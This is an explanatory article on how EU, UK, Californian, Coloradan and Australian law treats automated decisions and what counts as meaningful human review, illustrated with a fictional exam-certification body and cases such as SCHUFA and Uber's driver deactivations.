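# Automated decisions with limited human involvement: legal definitions, regulation and the case for mandatory human review

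## What is an automated decision, and where can a person take part in it?

An automated decision is an outcome for a person that software produces or largely determines. Banks use automated decisions to refuse credit, public agencies to set benefits, and employers to screen job applicants. The software may use artificial intelligence (AI) or only follow predefined rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers both kinds in its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

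Few of these systems work without any human involvement. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) examined migration and asylum systems in Europe and found that most of them assist officials rather than replace them. The argument is therefore usually about what the person contributes. Human involvement is meaningful when someone with the authority, knowledge and information to change the outcome considers the case before it takes effect. Without that, data protection lawyers in the EU and the UK call the decision solely automated, even if an employee's name is on the letter. A token review is a human step that exists on paper but does not influence the outcome.

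A fictional certification body examines candidates online. Its software analyses the recording of each exam, flags suspected cheating and drafts a penalty. A staff member must approve every draft before it is sent, and spends about 40 seconds on each. The penalty can be loss of the credential, and some candidates would lose their job as a result. Candidates can appeal after the penalty is issued.

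### From personal data to outcome

The chain begins with personal data, in this case the video, keystrokes, time spent on each answer and the candidate's identity details. A model converts these into a score, such as 83 out of 100 for suspected cheating. This step is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The statutory definition lists work performance, reliability and behaviour among the things a profile may cover, according to *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

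A score affects a person only once it is applied. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, an early analysis of the European rule, distinguished generating a profile from applying it, which means treating the person in light of it. At the certification body, a threshold links the two steps. If the score is above 80, the software flags the exam and recommends a penalty. The recommendation becomes an outcome when the staff member approves it, and the appeal opens only after that. The ICO gives a similar example from insurance. A system analyses drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as "safe" or "unsafe", turns the class into a risk score and bases the premium on that score.

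It is hard to say where in such a chain the decision lies, because managers set the threshold at 80, the model returned 83, and a staff member clicked. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) raises this problem for processes with several stages. It argues that focusing on the final step can distract from earlier automated steps that have already ruled out some outcomes, whatever a person does later. It also points out that a process with generally adequate human input can still leave some people with none. This happens at the certification body, where software alone clears everyone below the threshold, and nobody is likely to complain unless it has missed someone who cheated.

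A preliminary score can matter a good deal even when officials make the final decision. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool to sort applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor, and officers gave the riskier groups more scrutiny. When a migrants' rights group and a law firm challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", Palmiotto reports. The Home Office was right that the tool did not make the final decision, but it left out the closer scrutiny that applicants with high scores faced. In August 2020, before a court could hear the case, it promised to stop using the tool.

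### Fixed rules, predictive models and generative AI

The software in the chain may be very simple. A rule-based algorithm follows a decision tree, a formula or a step-by-step plan that people wrote: if X, then Y. In machine learning the computer works out the exact link between input and output, which makes the results harder to explain, according to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). (That text was a consultation draft of March 2025; Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the authority's guidelines at the end of July.)

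At the certification body, a fixed rule might void any exam in which a second person appears on camera. A predictive model would learn from past cases which patterns of gaze and typing were associated with cheating, then estimate the probability that each new candidate cheated. A staff member can quickly check the video for a second person, but to check the probability they would need to know which signals produced it and how often the model is wrong.

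Commentators and regulators disagree on whether applying a fixed rule counts as making a decision. Kalev and Vranjanin, in *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?*, hold that a website that accepts only American credit cards, or a filter that removes applicants with less than three years' experience, merely executes a decision that people have already made. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) takes the same view of a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. The data protection commissioner of Saxony, in Germany, took the opposite view in a 2019 activity report, which treated the automated filtering of job applicants as automated decision-making even where the criteria were predetermined. Kalev and Vranjanin criticise that report.

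The execution argument is convincing for payment cards but weaker where a rule replaces a judgement about conduct. A rule that voids every exam in which a second face appears on camera also penalises a candidate whose small child wandered in, and no manager considered that candidate when writing the rule.

Generative AI, which produces text and other content, can play a less visible part in a decision by summarising a file, drafting a recommendation or writing the letter to the candidate. The ICO regards a generated meeting summary as outside the UK rules in most cases, because it is unlikely to have a legal or similarly serious effect. A summary of a misconduct file could have such an effect if the approver reads it instead of the file. If it omits the candidate's explanation that a medical condition causes the odd eye movements, it has influenced the outcome even though the system gave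 no score. The EDPS notes more generally that even when software only offers recommendations, what the user sees already reflects a series of intermediate analytical steps.

### Where a person can enter

People can take part at several points, and their power over an individual case differs greatly from one to the next.

| Point of entry | At the certification body | What the person can affect |
|---|---|---|
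| Design | Managers choose the signals, the threshold and the scale of penalties | All cases in general, no case in particular |
| Data entry | An invigilator records identity details and notes | The input to one case |
| Prior approval | A staff member accepts or rejects the drafted penalty | One case, before the penalty takes effect |
| Fresh decision | An assessor studies the recording and the candidate's account and reaches a separate finding | One case, before the penalty or on appeal |
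| Later review | An appeal officer reconsiders a penalty already in force | One case, after its effects have begun |

The ICO does not count the work of designers and data clerks as meaningful involvement, because they never judge the result for a particular candidate. The EDPS considers oversight of a running system the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect.

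That timing separates prior approval, where a human must approve the outcome before it takes effect, from later review, where a human reconsiders it afterwards, usually because the affected person has asked. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a required approval as a gate, because the process yields no decision without the person's contribution. A power to veto or correct is a switch, because the process runs to its end unless someone intervenes. The two can look almost identical on a screen. Suppose the certification body changed its procedure so that each drafted penalty went out after 24 hours unless a staff member stopped it. The same staff would see the same drafts and the same button, but if the whole office were ill, the new procedure would penalise every flagged candidate, whereas the old one would have penalised nobody.

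For Baum and Laux, a review comes in time if it is finished before the body sends the penalties, however long that takes. A weekly batch review meets this test if the body holds all penalties until the review is over. A weekly audit of penalties already sent can only change how the system treats later candidates.

Practitioners often use looser terms for human involvement. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. However, Baum and Laux note that computer scientists apply "in the loop" both to people who label training examples and to a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation.

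A gate can still be a poor safeguard. Baum and Laux class any mandatory sign-off as a gate, "however routine", but add that the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to make the position effective. The certification body's approver holds a gate. In 40 seconds, the approver can read the draft but has hardly any time to watch the recording, so their view will come mostly from the software's account of the case. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse.

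Deciding afresh demands more of the assessor, who goes back to the evidence and can bring in facts that the software never had. In one example from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, an algorithm signals fraud because an amount is exceptionally high, but a person quickly spots a misplaced comma. In another, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the assessor notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. The authority also warns that people have biases of their own, and that removing these can be a reason to use an algorithm.

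Later review takes less work because most people never ask for it, but this also makes it weaker protection. Candidates have to know what happened and have the energy to object, and by then an employer may already have heard that they lost the credential.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The legal rule is older than most of the technology it now governs. In 1970s France, a news report exposed SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's records on every citizen through a single identifier, and the scandal eventually led to a data protection law. In *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, Djeffal (2020) describes how French legislators had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". They had no particular French system in mind and were legislating for the future.

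The government's 1976 bill covered only courts and public administration, and parliament extended it to private decisions. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any decision that assessed human conduct, even in part, on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions could use such processing, but not as their sole basis. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The bill became law no. 78-17 of 6 January 1978, which also created the French data protection commission, as the CNIL's *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980) records.

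Very few countries followed until the EU took up the idea. In 1990 the European Commission proposed a right not to be subject to administrative or private decisions based solely on an automated profile. It worried that institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" and leave them no influence over the result. By 1992 the Commission was also worried that human decision-makers may give too much weight to a machine's result because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character".

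Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected them, if those decisions rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct. The directive allowed exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Each member state had to put the directive into its own legislation, and Bygrave observed that a state could comply just by letting people invoke the right, so such decisions could go ahead whenever nobody objected.

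The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted on 27 April 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018, carried the rule over into Article 22. The article covers decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It no longer explicitly requires that the processing evaluate personal aspects. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judged it stronger on its face than Article 15, though with doubts. In 2014 the European Parliament had wanted a stronger rule that would bar profiling with legal or significant effects from being based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and would require a human assessment with an explanation. "Predominantly" was dropped during negotiations, and the meaning of "solely" has been disputed ever since.

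The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The ICO (2026) consulted on its draft guidance on the new articles from 31 March to 29 May.

Most laws in this field depend on how much of the decision was automated and how seriously it affects the person. A decision is significant if it has a legal or comparably serious effect, though each law words this threshold differently. Losing a credential probably qualifies. The degree of automation is easier to misjudge. After speaking with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO concluded that many of those with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

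## When does the law treat a decision as the machine's?

The wording of the law determines whether those employers were relying on solely automated decisions, and it differs between jurisdictions. Five versions are relevant here.

| Law | Words of the test | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | A decision "based solely on automated processing" | Has applied since 25 May 2018 |
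| UK: UK GDPR, Article 22A | "No meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California: state privacy regulations | Technology used to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making | In force; duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Output used to "materially influence" a decision | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
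| Australia: Australian Privacy Principle (APP) 1.7 | A program makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it | Starts on 10 December 2026 |

Under the European, British and Californian tests, a decision is not treated as the machine's if a person contributes enough to it, however much the software helped. The Colorado and Australian tests depend on what the software contributes, so the law may still apply even when a person reviews the decision conscientiously.

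### The EU: token reviews and other people's scores

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Article 29 Working Party, in which the EU's national data protection authorities met until 2018, said in its guidelines on automated decisions and profiling (WP251) that an organisation cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement", which rules out having an employee simply click "approve" on every case. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The working party last revised the guidelines in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board,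 endorsed them that May, but they do not bind courts.

The working party set no minimum review time and no minimum override rate, which is the share of machine recommendations that human reviewers change. The override rate is still useful evidence. If the certification body's approver rejected 12 of every 100 drafted penalties, the body could show that the approver influenced results. If the approver rejected none in a year, the review might have been a token one, or the software might have been right every time, so the body would also have to show what the approver looked at.

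The Court of Justice of the European Union decided the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions themselves.

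The court disagreed and held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led lenders to refuse consumer loans in almost every case. The judges also worried that people would be left without protection if only the refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

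This matters to anyone who buys scores. Suppose the certification body rents its exam software from a supplier, and the supplier calculates the 83 out of 100. If the body's staff draw strongly on that number, the supplier may be making an automated decision under Article 22, even though it never writes to candidates. The court did not define "strongly", and its ruling concerned a person's ability to repay a debt. The reasoning would extend naturally to a cheating score, but that is an inference, and it is less clear how it applies when one organisation both calculates and uses the score.

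### The UK: what a reviewer has to do

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, inserted by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. UK courts do not have to follow SCHUFA, which was decided after the UK left the EU, but this requirement gives them a separate reason to examine how heavily a reviewer relied on a score.

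The act also lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that classify particular cases as having or lacking meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore decide whether a 40-second approval counts as meaningful involvement, without amending the act.

The same act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". The certification body's approver has that opportunity in every case, even if they never use it. Parliament did not apply this wording to everyone, which suggests that meaningful involvement under Article 22A requires a person to actually take part in the decision.

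The ICO set out what that might be in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

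The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it every time they make a decision about a person, so the regulator rejects spot checks. If the certification body's staff looked closely at only one drafted penalty in ten, the decisions about the other nine candidates would have had no meaningful human involvement. The regulator also wants organisations to record how the human took part.

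The draft requires human involvement to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change the recommendation. In one of the regulator's examples, a bank sets credit limits by algorithm and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. That review comes too late to count. Likewise, if the certification body let penalties go out automatically after 24 hours unless someone stopped them, any candidate whose case nobody opened in time would have received a solely automated decision.

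Another example shows that a modest review can be enough. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The regulator treats this as meaningful involvement, but does not say whether the manager spoke to the employee or how long the review took. Lateness records are easy to check, however, and a manager can read a list of clock-in times in 40 seconds. A cheating score drawn from gaze and typing patterns is much harder to check. According to the draft, the complexity of profiling often makes its results hard for reviewers to explain or challenge.

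### California: three conditions for a reviewer

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. "Substantially" suggests a sliding scale, but the definition is closer to a checklist. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement, and involvement counts only if the reviewer meets three conditions:

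1. The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. The reviewer analyses the output together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
3. The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business is using automated decision-making technology unless it meets all three conditions. If it meets them, it falls outside the definition even if its reviewer agrees with the software in most cases. The second condition is the hardest for the certification body to meet, because the recording is clearly relevant but the approver has no time to watch it.

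The state's privacy agency had first proposed a wider definition. Its November 2024 draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, meaning that a person used the output as a key factor. The agency dropped this in 2025, but Australia has now adopted almost the same idea.

### Colorado and Australia: how much the software contributed

Colorado's SB 26-189 applies when software's output materially influences a decision, even if the software replaces no one. On the ordinary meaning of "materially influences", a penalty drafted by software meets this test if the approver usually accepts it, even if the approver is well trained and free to reject it. A tool that only formats a candidate's file does not meet it. The cases in between are harder, and no court has decided them, because the act is not yet in effect.

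Australia gives more explanation of its test. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, consulted on it in May. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) sets out how the government's explanatory memorandum defines the test's two terms. A program's contribution is "substantially" related to a decision if it is a key factor in facilitating the human's decision-making, and "directly" related if it has a direct connection with making the decision.

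If a spreadsheet formula scores people who call a domestic violence crisis line, and a staff member relies on the score to decide whose call to take first, the formula is substantially and directly related to the decision. A formula that calculates a caller's age from their date of birth may be directly related to the decision but not substantially, because it only does arithmetic. Both formulas use the same technology but differ in how much the human relies on the result. California, by contrast, expressly excludes spreadsheets from its definition unless they replace human decision-making.

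The regulator's aged-care example is less clear. Staff at a fictional agency that decides whether elderly people qualify for support use a generative AI chatbot to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend who is eligible. Staff always have oversight and base the final decision on the chatbot's recommendation. In May the regulator asked respondents whether this use was substantially and directly related to the decisions, but gave no answer itself.

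The final guidance came out on 30 September 2026, when the regulator announced it in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Carroll & O'Dea, *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026), the regulator considers that the rule will usually cover what a machine-learning or generative AI tool contributes to a significant decision, unless the tool's output is under "extensive human oversight and control". By that standard, the aged-care agency is probably covered. Its staff have oversight, but they base their decisions on what the chatbot recommends, and nothing in the example suggests that they check the recommendation against the applicant's file.

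How much oversight is "extensive" remains uncertain. Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026) lists the factors in the guidance: how far people rely on the output, whether they can override it and how likely they are to do so, whether the output is advisory or determinative, how well the decision-maker can see what the program did and why, and how complex the program is and how closely it fits into the workflow. Because the likelihood of an override matters, a manager's power to reject recommendations counts for little if the manager never uses it. HopgoodGanim's *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* gives the example of an AI tool that assesses employees and recommends their annual bonuses, which may still be within the rule even though a manager approves the final amounts.

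An organisation can also fall within the Australian rule without buying any decision software. In the regulator's view, an employer has "arranged for" a program if it merely permits staff to use a chatbot to draft the performance assessments that determine promotions. Similar reasoning would apply to a certification body whose staff paste misconduct files into a chatbot.

Responsibility for bought-in software generally lies with the buyer. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) warns that organisations which procure, configure or rely on another company's software may be covered. The May paper suggested that a developer who hosts such software but does not use it may only be operating it. Under EU law, however, the SCHUFA judgment can make the supplier of a score responsible.

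The Australian rule is broad partly because it requires only a description in the organisation's privacy policy and creates no general right to human review. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) reports that the regulator aims to give people the information they need to use their rights under other laws. The guidance is "not strictly binding", according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026), but it indicates how the regulator will enforce the rule.

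### Are membership, certification and discipline significant?

These laws do not cover a decision, even a fully automated one, if its effect on the person is too small. The EU and the UK use an open standard of legal or similarly significant effects. California has a closed list, Colorado names areas of life, and Australia combines a general standard with examples. None of the five has a separate category for professional bodies.

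| Law | Membership | Certification | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably, if the decision ends a contract or affects someone's work | Probably | Probably for suspension or expulsion; uncertain for a warning |
| UK | Probably, on the same grounds | Probably | Probably; uncertain for a minor warning |
| California | Not listed | Uncertain | Listed for education and employment only |
| Colorado | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
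| Australia | Probably | Probably | Probably |

In the EU, the working party's examples of legal effects include cancelling a contract and interfering with the freedom to associate with others. Expelling a member usually ends a contract, and losing a certificate may do so too. A similarly significant effect has to be great enough to deserve attention. The working party mentioned decisions that deny someone a job opportunity or put them at a serious disadvantage. Losing a credential that employers require fits that description, but losing an optional certificate that few employers have heard of fits it less well.

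The ICO's draft is more specific and counts the refusal of a licence and the issuing of a penalty as legal effects. Its factors for similarly significant effects include employment opportunities and reputation, and under reputation it mentions automated scores that influence "professional standing". A public finding of cheating affects professional standing at least as much as such a score, though the regulator may have had rating systems in mind more than disciplinary panels.

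Under a further rule in the draft, an organisation that handles many cases should apply the legal safeguards to everyone unless it can confidently separate the people a decision affects seriously from those it doesn't. The same decision may be trivial for one candidate and lead to another losing their job. A certification body seldom knows which candidates have an employer waiting for the result, so it would be unwise to treat some penalties as minor.

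California's list covers financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Education includes credentials such as degrees, diplomas and certificates, as well as suspension and expulsion. A vocational certificate that follows a course fits easily. A professional certificate from a body that only runs exams might fit, but the heading is about educational opportunities, and the body could argue that it offers none. Employment includes hiring, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. These are decisions employers make about their workers, and a professional association does not employ its members. California's rules also apply only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so they do not cover many professional associations.

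Colorado's act also covers education and employment. A person who cannot work without a credential has a good argument that losing it affects an employment opportunity. The certifying body would reply that it decides about the credential and leaves employment decisions to employers.

Australia's statute gives three examples: decisions about statutory benefits, decisions that affect rights under a contract, agreement or arrangement, and decisions that affect access to a significant service or support. Membership and certification rules will often amount to a contract or arrangement. To interpret "interests", the OAIC also drew on administrative law, which protects livelihood and reputation, and on a Western Australian list that includes cancelling a licence, disciplining an employee and imposing a penalty. The effect must be more than trivial and may be good or bad for the person.

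### The certification body under all five tests

Suppose first that the certification body keeps its 40-second approval, and that the drafted penalty is loss of the credential.

Then suppose the body sends every flagged case to a panel of three assessors. They watch the recording, hear the candidate and write their own finding before any penalty takes effect. They are trained on the software and its error rate, and the software's score is in the file. The table assumes that the body is large enough, and has the right legal form, for each law to apply.

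| Law | Is the penalty covered after a 40-second approval? | Is it covered after a fresh hearing? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably yes | Probably no |
| UK | Probably yes | Probably no |
| California | **Uncertain:** the approver fails the second condition, but the credential may not be on the list | No |
| Colorado | **Uncertain:** the influence is clear, but the credential may not be in a listed field | **Uncertain** |
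| Australia | Probably yes | **Uncertain** |

In the EU and the UK, the present procedure probably fails for a similar reason, since the approver has the authority to reject a draft and acts in time but does not consider the evidence behind it. This is not certain because neither law sets a minimum length for a review. In an easy case, where the draft includes a short clip of a second person dictating answers, 40 seconds might be enough. The body would still need a different procedure for harder cases, because the ICO expects a meaningful review of each one.

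The panel comfortably meets the British and Californian criteria, but SCHUFA leaves some doubt in the EU. If the three assessors watched the recording but upheld every score above 80, a candidate could argue that they had drawn strongly on the score and that the hearing was a formality. The body could best respond with written findings based on the recording and the candidate's account, and with cases where the panel disagreed with the software.

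In Colorado and Australia, having a human panel does not settle whether the decision counts as the machine's, because there would have been no hearing without the software's flag. The body could argue that a flag only opens a case, as an invigilator's complaint would, and that the finding depends on what the assessors saw and heard. Most of the Australian factors support this argument, because the panel relies little on the score and can easily depart from it. The argument would be stronger if the assessors saw the score only after writing their finding. But the decision to accuse someone may itself be significant, for instance if the body suspends the credential until the hearing, and the software is a key factor in that decision.

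Neither procedure affects the candidates whom the software clears by itself. Those clearances can still fall under the general rules in the EU and the UK, which are not limited to harmful decisions. This is fairly clear in the UK act, because its separate rule for law enforcement covers only "adverse" effects and Article 22A does not contain that word. Australia expressly includes decisions that benefit the person. If clearing a candidate leads directly to a certificate, the body may be making solely automated significant decisions about most of the people it examines, even if a panel hears every accusation afresh.

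## What does European Union law require before a machine may decide?

If the certification body's 40-second approvals are token reviews, its penalties are solely automated decisions with a significant effect, which Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies. The body can comply by making the human involvement meaningful, so that the article no longer applies, or by leaving the decision to the software under an exception and giving candidates the rights that come with it.

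The Article 29 Working Party read Article 22 of the GDPR as a general prohibition on fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the Court of Justice agreed in SCHUFA. A decision that breaches the article is therefore unlawful even if the person affected never complains. The text itself gives people "the right not to be subject to" such a decision, which could also mean that they must object first, as some countries allowed under the 1995 directive.

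### The three exceptions

An organisation may use a solely automated decision if this is necessary to enter into or carry out a contract with the person. In the working party's view, the decision is not necessary if the organisation could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. As an example of necessity, its guidelines describe an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without software.

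The certification body has a contract with each candidate, but it already pays someone to approve every penalty, so it would struggle to argue that nobody could watch the flagged recordings. It has a better case for not watching the recordings of candidates the software clears, because there are far more of them and watching every exam in full might cost more than the exam fees bring in.

The next exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided that the law also protects the people affected. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, for example, lets insurers grant a customer's claim automatically. A professional body's own rules do not count as law here, even if they clearly provide for automated penalties.

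The last exception is explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, and a candidate who has to tick a box to sit an exam they need for work has little choice. The exam body could offer a real alternative, such as an exam with a human invigilator at the same price. Even then, candidates can withdraw their consent at any time, and one who hears that the software has recommended a penalty has a strong reason to withdraw it before the body issues the penalty.

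The rule is stricter for sensitive data, which includes data on health, ethnic origin, religion and trade union membership, and biometric data used to identify someone. Even where one of the three exceptions applies, an organisation may base a solely automated decision on such data only if the person has given explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest allows it, so a contract alone is not enough. The organisation must also have suitable safeguards in place.

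This could affect the certification body in two ways. If its software uses facial recognition to confirm candidates' identities, it processes biometric data. The cheating score might also reflect a candidate's health, because a tremor or an eye condition can change the patterns the model measures. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveal sensitive information can count as sensitive (C-184/20). A candidate with such a condition could rely on that ruling, though the court has not applied it to exam software.

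### What the person can demand afterwards

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must set the safeguards.

These rights lead to a review after the decision. The working party expects this reviewer to do much the same as one who approves decisions beforehand, and also to consider anything the person adds. The organisation normally has one month to tell the person what it has done about the request, and can take two more if the case is complex. The GDPR does not suspend the decision in the meantime, so a candidate who wins the review could still have spent three months without the credential.

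To contest a score, a candidate also has to know roughly how it was produced. Under Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR, an organisation must tell people that it makes solely automated decisions about them and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences. It must provide this information when it obtains their data, and again if they ask for access.

The Court of Justice explained what "meaningful" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the check properly, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already told her enough.

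The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

An agency that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision generally ruled out access to trade secrets, but national law cannot rule it out in advance.

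A useful letter from the certification body might tell the candidate that the score was 83, that long glances away from the screen during two questions raised it most, and that it would have been 61 without them, well below the threshold. The candidate could then respond with a doctor's note. It would not be enough to write that "our AI detected suspicious behaviour", and sending the model's code would not help either. The body needs the details about the score from its supplier and would be wise to secure them in the contract before any candidate asks.

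### Uber's drivers in court

Uber drivers have used Article 22 both in court and through a regulator. In the court case, Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software signalled fraud. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's argument that employees of a specialist risk team in Kraków had reviewed the cases.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that the employees' part in the decisions was much more than purely symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers enough information. By then the daily penalties had added up to €584,000.

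In this case, Uber had people in the process but lost because it could not prove what they contributed. That makes the case more important for the certification body than the much larger fine that followed. The certification body would be in a similar position if its only evidence of human review were a log showing that an approver clicked "accept".

### The fine of €824,990,000

The regulatory case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024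 for transferring their data outside the EU.

The Dutch data protection authority's decision on Uber's automated deactivation of drivers is dated 17 August 2026 and concerns conduct from 2018 to 2022. The authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The CNIL reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The decisions significantly affected drivers because they could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026).

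The authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) puts the fine at 1.85% of €44.5 billion. The GDPR allows up to 4% for breaches of this kind, so the fine was a little under half the maximum. The maximum depends on turnover in the year before the decision rather than at the time of the conduct, so Uber's growth since 2022 raised it.

Uber called the fine disproportionate, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions* (2026). It said suspensions for suspected fraud, such as needless detours to inflate fares, were usually brief, and that a human reviewed such cases before any permanent ban. It denied ever automating permanent deactivation, including for low ratings. It also said few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

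The figure of 126 helps Uber less than it appears to, because it covers only one of the five years and excludes everyone suspended over suspected fraud. In the more serious dispute, over permanent bans, the regulator and Uber disagree about whether a person took part in the decisions at all. Evidence from the time should be able to settle that.

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that a temporary block did not affect drivers seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. The regulator has now taken the opposite view. If that view stands, a certification body that automatically suspends credentials until a hearing would probably need an exception for the suspension as well as for the final penalty.

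Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine. No court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026. Reuters reports that PersonalData.IO, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### Platform workers: a human must take the decision

The EU has since adopted a stricter rule for people who work through digital platforms. Under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. The rule protects self-employed drivers and couriers as well as employees. It has no exception for contracts or consent, and it covers even brief suspensions.

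Workers also have the right to an explanation of decisions that software made or supported. If the platform restricts, suspends or terminates an account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A worker who asks for a review must receive a reasoned written reply within two weeks, considerably sooner than the GDPR requires.

The directive does not define how much a person must do to "take" a decision. It does require platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It also protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Article 22 offers no such protection, so a reviewer may have every formal power to reject a recommendation and still fear the consequences.

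Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. They were still doing this in late August, according to IO+, so some may well have missed the deadline. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so in a country that has not yet put it into law, a driver who loses an account will still depend mainly on the GDPR and existing national law.

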